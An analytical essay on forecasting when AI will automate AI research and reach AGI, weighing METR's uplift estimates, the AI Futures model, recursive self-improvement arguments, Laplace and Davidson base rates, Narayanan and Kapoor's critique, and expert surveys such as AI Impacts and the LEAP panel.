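| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

"Research taste" means skill at choosing what to investigate, designing the experiment and interpreting the result. The July date in that row comes from a single set of assumptions and the September date from a range of them, or the reverse. Either way, allowing for uncertainty changes the date little. The method based on uplift per index point gives December if employees' reports of their uplift are accurate, and July if AI was automating little a year ago and all of the speed-up has come since.

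Four of the methods assume that automation will not further speed up progress, which tends to make their dates too late. The labor estimate may give dates that are too early, because employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them. Earlier surveys of programmers and the enthusiasm of people who work at AI companies are both reasons to take that possibility seriously.

 In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had actually slowed them down.

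The six methods' dates cluster in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic from a single year. If the company's benchmark scores or its employees' reports are misleading, several of the dates will be wrong. The writer Benjamin Todd also extrapolated Anthropic's automation data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his forecast that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of the year. This matches the table's "late 2027", as expected, because both forecasts use the same data.

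The full model produces many possible futures, each with its own assumptions, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. For the filtered model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. SAR arrives by February 2027 in half of those. When they also required progress to be 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, the dates moved later, because acceleration is less steep in the remaining futures.

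February looks too early for another reason. In the middle case among the filtered futures, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI couldn't design a single useful evaluation. Both could be true, since a median researcher might also fail that test, and Anthropic has stronger models than the public ones METR tested. But a forecaster should check the assumption about research taste before trusting the date.

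The team's final judgment is that, without a deliberate slowdown, SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This is more cautious than the filtered model's forecast. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### When the model is surprised

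In August, the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. After measuring a speedup that large, a forecaster can doubt the model, the measurement or both.

Suppose she starts at 4% and thinks METR would report a figure this high 60% of the time if the speed-up were real, but 10% of the time if it were much smaller. Her probability that it is real should then rise to 20%. To reach 50%, she would have to start at about 14%, so she must already have doubted the model. Lifland and colleagues attributed the mismatch mostly to the model. They had some reason to because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But that estimate comes from the same company, so it is not fully independent.

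Their explanation of the error is preliminary. They considered whether the model's settings or its structure were wrong, but reached no strong conclusion. The first possible cause they list is how the model treats coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder level. If AI that does nearly all the coding already speeds up research a great deal, a model that attributes most of the speedup to full automation will predict the acceleration too late.

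### The feedback argument

The shortest forecasts rely on an argument that AI progress will feed on itself:

1. AI already does a large share of the work of AI research.
2. More research work produces better algorithms, even with the same chips.
3. Better algorithms produce better AI, which can do more of the research and do it better.
4. Each round of improvement helps research by more than enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next.
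5. So progress keeps accelerating until it runs into some limit, and the limit is far above human ability.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's report to support the premise that AI already does much of the work. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training computation. If each normally supplies half of the growth and only algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If algorithms supply two-thirds of the growth, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

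Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments are equally important, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of each. Doubling that progress without more chips takes four times the labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes more labor every month. Cotra arrives at a labor uplift of about 10, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12.

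Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She writes that if better AI raises the uplift further, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This result depends heavily on the square root, which implies that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips, since a hundred times the labor would always give ten times the progress. Another standard formula, the harmonic mean, treats labor and chips as much poorer substitutes for each other. With ten times the labor and the same chips, progress is 2 / (1/10 + 1), or 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labor can make it twice as fast. If METR's figures hold up, that formula is too pessimistic, because algorithms at Anthropic are probably already improving more than twice as fast. But a ceiling of four or five times would fit all of METR's observations and would still stop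 the loop well before superintelligence.

People who expect a fast loop reply that better researchers need fewer chips because they choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and notice sooner when one has failed. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on research taste, the ability that benchmarks measure worst.

Some evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI has so far helped more with speed than with choosing good ideas. One researcher told METR that just coding and running an idea used to take a day or two, and that he now tries more of them, 凤凰网 reports. Others give AI agents ten ideas at once. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa of METR's estimate of Anthropic's uplift, a commenter who works in product development said his team could test ideas faster and more cheaply, but good ones turned up about as often as before.

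If the success rate stays constant, running ten times as many tests produces ten times as many good ideas. But it also uses about ten times the computing power, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep doing this for long. Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If researchers must train a large model for two months to learn whether a method works at scale, writing the code in a minute saves them little time.

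According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That supports the loop's early rounds, but it is much weaker evidence that the gains will outrun the growing difficulty through many orders of magnitude, where small differences matter a great deal. If the first doubling of research efficiency takes six months and each further doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take a little over two years. If each takes 20% longer instead, they take thirteen years. Nobody can yet tell from a single year of faster progress which of these is closer to the truth.

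### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Three weeks after METR published its report, Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed these questions on Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo put the probability of AI that outperforms experts before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Both figures are personal judgments rather than the output of a model.

Kokotajlo's own forecast is most of a year later than that of a model he helped build. He told Patel that there was a slightly better than even chance that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, but that it might take until 2028 or 2029. The filtered model gives even odds of reaching SAR, which is close to full automation, by February 2027. His later estimate seems sensible, given that the model had just made a large error, though nobody could derive the size of the adjustment from the model.

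He then adds steps that the trend lines don't cover. He thinks that once AI does all the research, progress will more likely than not accelerate a lot, and current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear fairly quickly. Erdil traces most of his disagreement to this part of the argument. He says there isn't enough evidence to give a high probability to a software-only singularity, in which AI improves enormously on a fixed stock of chips.

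Their numbers could differ for that reason alone. Suppose both thought there was a 75% chance that companies would automate AI research early enough for a fast loop to produce expert-beating AI before 2029. If Kokotajlo gave the loop a 70% chance of working and Erdil gave it 27%, their forecasts would be about 53% and 20%. They could agree about every benchmark score, time horizon and uplift survey and still reach these different forecasts, because no AI company has yet run the loop without people in it.

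## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

No AI company has run the research loop without people, so some forecasters take the outside view, which means setting aside how AI works and asking how often comparable things have happened. Kokotajlo mostly takes the inside view, forecasting from details of the case such as AI's research taste and the supply of chips. A forecaster who takes the outside view chooses a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide a forecast, and starts from the base rate, the frequency of the outcome in that class. If a tenth of ambitious research programs had reached their goal within thirty years, she would start at 10% for the next one.

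But every event belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates usually differ. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quotes an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has long studied forecasting. In 2015 no country had ever left the eurozone, so a Greek exit had no direct precedent. But it would have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, and a forecaster could count past cases of each. AGI is likewise a hard problem in computer science, a general-purpose technology, and something people have promised for decades without delivering.

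METR's time horizons show a trend in one quantity within AI, and anyone who extends that trend to forecast superintelligence has to decide what length of task would count as superhuman. A base rate requires no such threshold, but it also doesn't account for how close AI has come to one. A forecaster can use both by asking how often exponential trends in other technologies lasted as long as her forecast requires.

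### Seventy years without AGI

The simplest base rate for AGI uses only the history of AI research. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen every day so far. Under his rule of succession, if *s* of *n* trials have succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed trials.

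Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so the field has gone 70 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial, after n straight failures, at 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72, or about 1.4%. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81, which leaves about a 12% chance of AGI within ten years. The median date is 2097, 71 years away.

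This calculation starts from odds that are too high. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that someone applying the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. No one familiar with research would have accepted those odds. A forecaster who starts with them and has no other evidence will still be too optimistic after 70 years of failure.

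The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Trial length matters much less today. After 70 years, the forecast for the next ten is between 12% and 13% with either length.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had built her model from biological anchors. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort goes into AI each year, and that AGI hasn't arrived. (He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.) That person's estimate is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence. Davidson calls it semi-informative because it includes some common sense about how long hard research takes.

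Davidson's main change is to replace Laplace's 50% for the first year with a much lower figure, 1/*N*. In the version he uses most, after *n* years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next *k* years is *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2. He looked at four reference classes to choose *N*. The table applies his formula to each at the end of 2026.

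| Comparison | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 2 | 12% |
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields, optimistic estimate | 1 in 50 | 8% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Under 1 in 130 | Under 5% |
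| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 4% |
| Ambitious goals of serious research fields, conservative estimate | 1 in 300 | 3% |

Davidson considers all of these arguments fairly weak. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but solving one is not much like building AGI. The research fields are the most relevant, and he lists 11 of their achievements, which took a median of 75 years. If AGI took as long, it would arrive in 2031. But everything on the list succeeded, so we can't use the list to estimate how often such efforts fail. Davidson's conservative estimate is partly an attempt to correct for this.

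A forecaster who starts with a low probability should also lower it only slightly after repeated failure. Someone who began at 1 in 300 a year should, after 70 years without AGI, have moved only to 1 in 370. AI's long history of disappointment therefore has little effect on the forecast in Davidson's framework, though people often cite it as a reason to expect more disappointment. A forecaster who in 2021 gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 would need to have believed, before the research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

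### Counting effort instead of years

Counting calendar years gives 1957 as much weight as 2026, though the field is far larger now, so Davidson also tried counting effort. He applied the same rule to the same history each time, starting from Laplace's 50%. With each calendar year as a trial, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With each year of one researcher's work as a trial, he got 71%, which implies that the field would do about two and a half times as much work from 2020 to 2036 as in all its history before 2020. With each 1% increase in the total work done so far as a trial, he got 14%.

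Davidson prefers the 1% version because ideas tend to get harder to find, so a field has to keep growing by a constant proportion to maintain its rate of progress. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. With more realistic starting chances than Laplace's, he got these probabilities for AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
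| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The central estimate doubles from 4% to 8% because AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year contained more trials than it would in a typical field. Counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the high estimates because it excludes most of the failed trials. Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

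His forecasts of spending are out of date. One of his two scenarios had the most expensive training run costing $100 million by 2036, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that. Someone who measures trials by computing power should therefore expect more of them by 2036 than that scenario allowed, though some have already happened without producing AGI.

A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to Davidson's report, calls the whole method useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a probability. Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over time. He also modeled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. After about fifty years, the two models' yearly probabilities agreed to within a factor of two. This mostly meets the objection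 to trials but doesn't help with choosing a starting chance, which Davidson admits is highly subjective.

### Failed predictions, fusion and growth

In public arguments about AGI, people more often use other comparisons, and a popular one is the record of earlier predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to seem important but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

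This record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust a date given without supporting reasons. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because the predictions all failed for the same reason. Fifty failed predictions of AGI by 2000 add no evidence beyond the fact that it hadn't arrived by then, which Laplace's rule already counts. Today's company leaders also don't fit the old pattern, since most of them give dates within five years and we will soon know whether they were right.

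Skeptics also point to nuclear fusion, which physicists have pursued since the early 1950s and still supplies no power grid. But the class of "long-promised technologies that haven't arrived" contains only failures, just as the 11 achievements Davidson uses are all successes. A fair class would include everything a serious field once promised, including powered flight and the Moon landing as well as fusion. Nobody seems to have a complete list, which is why Davidson's estimates for this class range from 1 in 50 to 1 in 300, with a lower bound of 1 in 3,000.

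Accelerations in economic growth point the other way. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years in the farming era and every 15 years in the industrial era. After another jump of that size, it would double every three months. A 15-year doubling would have seemed as absurd to a farmer in 1500 as a three-month doubling seems to some people now. But two jumps are a very small sample, and the rate again depends on the unit. Per calendar year, two jumps in about 12,000 years is a rate of 1 in 6,000. Davidson, who also assumes two transformations, weights each year by how much technology advanced in it and gets an upper limit of 1 in 130 for a modern year, about 45 times the calendar-year rate.

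AI benchmarks are the comparison most favorable to short timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark's scale within two years of its release. A forecaster who always predicted "sooner than people think" would have done well on them. However, researchers write a benchmark when models can already do a little of it and when they can score the answers. We can't use that short wait to estimate how long AI will need for work that nobody knows how to score.

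### The case against using these numbers

Given how much these classes disagree, Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not rely on such probabilities at all. Their 2024 essay is about the risk of human extinction from AI, but most of the argument applies to arrival dates too:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with similar past cases, with a reliable theory, or with a record of good judgment.
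3. No past cases are similar enough. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
4. No reliable theory exists. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because physics connects them with the thousands of small ones already observed. Estimates based on the brain's computing power rest on far shakier assumptions.
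5. No track record can show skill at this question, because it is unlike the questions on which forecasters have proved themselves.
6. So governments should not base restrictive policies on these probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor strengthen the fifth premise with a thought experiment about extinction forecasts. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better, so we can't tell from a good record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. This argument doesn't apply to timelines, where the disputed probabilities are more like 20% and 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and agreed with a 96% forecast on the site Metaculus that machines would match people on certain graduate exams before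 2040, but they complained that passing exams means little for policy.

The most common reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a plan costs $1 billion and would save $20 billion if AGI arrived by 2030. A government that rejects the plan on financial grounds is acting as if the chance of AGI by 2030 were below 5%. A reader of the essay similarly argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

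They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom, and that governments should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible, but it still requires a judgment about how probable a harm must be to justify a restriction. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends adding other tools for handling uncertainty, and Sarma and colleagues would have officials plan for a range of scenarios. Either approach makes the exact figure less important, but officials still have to decide which scenarios to leave out. They leave out an alien invasion, for example, because they think it very unlikely.

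Davidson instead replies that several weak classes together can provide a starting point even if none is convincing alone. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to starting annual chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000. The first implies a 41% chance of getting through 70 years without AGI, and the second 93%. After 70 years without AGI, her weights should therefore be about 31% and 69%, which gives a 3% chance of AGI in the next ten years. This is better than choosing one class and ignoring the other. But the initial weights are guesses, and averaging can't remove an error that all the classes share, such as ignoring what AI can already do.

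The blogger Scott Alexander uses the outside view more loosely. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He reasons mainly from time horizons, but leaves some probability for very late dates because some smart people expect them. He also sides with the later forecasts within the AI Futures Project, partly for "cowardly Outside View reasons". Allowing for error is reasonable when well-informed people disagree, but without a count of how often he has been wrong in such disputes, he can only guess how much to allow.

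### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have their own comparison class, which they use to understand AI's effects rather than to calculate a probability. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's likely impact to that of the industrial revolution. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they claim that society will change only as fast as people and organizations can.

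Software is their main example. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. In a September note, he wrote that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects other professions to follow the same course over a couple of decades. AI must become more reliable, companies must connect it to their existing systems, and regulators must change rules written for people. Some delays are physical or legal, such as clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

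In July Narayanan said his claim holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that it would automatically lead to superintelligence. He relied partly on AI's lack of creativity then, but set that argument aside in September, which was wise given what AI has since done in mathematics. He now argues that AI may do every task people can specify, while people do the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. Research would then still move at a human pace.

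Much of this view is compatible with short timelines. Electricity took decades to transform factories after engineers had working generators, but that delay can't be used to estimate how long the generator took to invent. Someone could expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and a mostly familiar economy in 2035. Ordinary economic statistics therefore can't settle when AI will overtake experts. In May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American growth was average and unemployment below 5%. Those figures are consistent with slow adoption, but also with the view that the big effects start only once AI can do whole jobs.

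The two sides disagree mainly about the interstitial work. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura argues that the debate depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can, including managing other AIs. He says he has heard no explanation of why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record any kind of work and train AI on the recordings. His argument gives Narayanan some reason to specify which interstitial tasks AI couldn't learn this way, but showing that a method would work in principle doesn't establish when AI will be able to do everything people can.

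Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Alexander's median for the same delay with AGI is 10 years. He points out that a company adopting computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software, whereas AGI could do that work itself. AI has also spread faster than personal computers so far. This seems a fair use of a reference class, because he starts from the closest past case and adjusts it for a specific difference. His median for the time from AGI to AI that is smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is only four years, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading.

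### When to abandon a slow base rate

One product release shouldn't change anyone's forecast much. Some people adopted the normal-technology view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) asked how good those people's evidence could have been if one release changed their minds. The same question applies to people who shortened their timelines after one impressive release.

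Sarma and colleagues suggest two better triggers for rethinking long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Public models haven't clearly met the first. They were at about 27 hours on METR's tasks in November, though at the current pace they would pass 80 hours in the spring of 2027. Whether the second has happened depends on what counts as research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May, but in September Narayanan pointed out that the highest level of automation on the company's chart was still 0%.

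Tests of open-ended research have so far favored the skeptics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human method's gains. Kapoor and colleagues report a separate test in which expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents. The first experiment covered only one method, and both experiments used models that companies will soon replace, so the results are better evidence about 2026 than about 2028.

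METR, on the other hand, estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. One reason for caution, according to Salvaggio, is that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to list its shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But even if the estimate is right, faster progress alone has little effect on a base rate. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 2.7% chance by the end of 2028, or 5.3% if each of the next two years counts as two.

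Evidence that AI is already close should move a forecaster much further, and base rates leave it out by design. To get from 2.7% to Erdil's 20%, she would have to think this evidence is about nine times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 as if it isn't. To reach 50%, the lower end of Kokotajlo's forecast, she would need a factor of about 36. (The event Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast, AI that beats every human expert, is slightly more demanding than Davidson's AGI.) A factor of nine seems easy to defend at the end of 2026, when AI does much of the coding at a leading laboratory and handles tasks that take skilled people days. A factor of 36 is harder to defend, because most of the strongest evidence comes from work that a computer can check, and much of that evidence overlaps.

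The starting point still matters a great deal. Suppose two forecasters agree that the evidence is 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by the end of 2028 as it is otherwise. The forecaster who started from Laplace's rule should then give AGI by that date a 36% chance, while the one who started from Davidson's 1 in 300 should give it 10%.

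## What expert surveys, forecaster panels and markets say

Two forecasters who agree about the evidence can still give probabilities of 36% and 10%, so it seems risky to rely on either alone. Researchers have long put the same question to many people and combined the answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the practice back to a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s. They also report a vote at a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop, where 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% thought they never would.

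Groups of experts have become far more optimistic since then, but they still give later dates than most heads of AI companies do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a less demanding definition than later surveys use. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

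| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People at two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |

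The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences, most of whom wanted to build general AI, made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered. They also knew the organizers, who had hosted them in Oxford about ten days before sending the questions. The other groups all gave dates around 2050.

AI Impacts has run a much larger series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI venues and uses the stricter definition of HLMI, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined forecast of 738 participants gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. In October 2023, with 2,778 participants, the 50% date was 2047.

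That is a shift of thirteen years in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also expanded its pool from two venues to six, so new respondents may account for some of the change.

Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023 responded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this did little to bias the results. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. The group also looked up details of many people who hadn't replied, and found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. Those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than others, so the survey would have given a slightly earlier date if they had replied at the average rate. These checks can't rule out that people with strong views about timelines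 were more likely to answer, but a bias large enough to move the forecast from 2028 to 2047 seems very unlikely.

AI Impacts polled over 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and released the results in 2026. The median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The 2054 estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey, whose respondents gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do every task better than people, which ought to include mathematics.

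### How the wording changes the date

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation, in both cases better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The date for occupations is 69 years later, but it shouldn't be later at all, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* discusses the results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

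Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation of labor requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines "could be built". A more likely explanation is that the two questions lead respondents to picture different things. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answer questions about particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and think of a job that machines will take over late. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon's working day will probably give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in the abstract.

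The survey also varied how it asked for a timeline. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the year by which the event is 10%, 50% or 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they give the probability that it happens within, say, 10 or 20 years. Someone with a definite timeline would give consistent answers in both, but most people don't have one. They work out an answer on the spot, and it depends on whether they start from a probability or a year. A researcher asked for the 50% year might say "25 years from now", but if asked how likely HLMI is within 25 years, might find that a bold claim and say 30%. The fixed-years framing tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the dates by ten to fifteen years when the definition is unchanged.

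Changing a question's wording can shift the forecast date as much as the forecast shifted between 2022 and 2023. Wording can't explain that shift between years, because AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in both and assigned the framings at random. The survey is therefore much better at showing which way opinion is moving than at giving a date.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has polled since June 2025, is the best source for a current group estimate. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also polls the public and a group of superforecasters, who have top records in tournaments on short-range and mostly geopolitical questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three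 times as long as an AI Impacts survey takes.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

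The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, which is 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or about 40%. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065, which puts the experts' median date at about 2057. The conversion is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the experts' individual products, but a date in the late 2050s is a fairer summary than 2050.

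Several features of the question push the date later. AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. One stubborn occupation is enough to delay it. If there were 100 occupations and AI had a 99% chance of mastering each by some date, independently of the others, its chance of mastering all of them would be only 37%. In reality the chances would be closely linked, so the effect is smaller, but it always works in the same direction. (A footnote in the institute's write-up describes the event as beating "top human performance", which would be harder still.)

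The system must also be on sale, so a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research wouldn't count. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. This price limit is looser than AI Impacts' definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than people, and it probably adds little delay. If the first capable system cost 20 times as much as a person and prices halved every six months, it would qualify after a year.

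The requirement that a majority of panelists agree the criteria have been met could matter more. Nobody can easily check every occupation, and panelists who want to see effects in the economy first might wait years before agreeing. Forecasters therefore have to predict what evidence the panelists will accept as well as how the technology will develop.

The institute once misreported a forecast of panelists' answers as the probability of an outcome. In an early wave, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" thinks there is no chance that most will. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the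 difference, as an update to *Introducing LEAP* acknowledges. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability of a majority.

Another result from the eighth wave suggests how much these conditions matter. The institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. Yet their answers imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will have agreed by 2039 that AGI exists. The figures differ partly because one is an average and the other comes from medians. The rest of the difference suggests that a fair number of experts can imagine AI changing the world as much as agriculture did without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

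The spring figures are still the panel's latest on AGI. The ninth wave, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government might restrict the release of a model. The tenth, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered AI's possible benefits.

### Polling people who worry about AI

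In February 2026, two months before the LEAP panel answered a similar question, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The summit is an invitation-only meeting for people who work on catastrophic risks, a very different group from the LEAP panel. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, and half fell between 2031 and 2036. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030.

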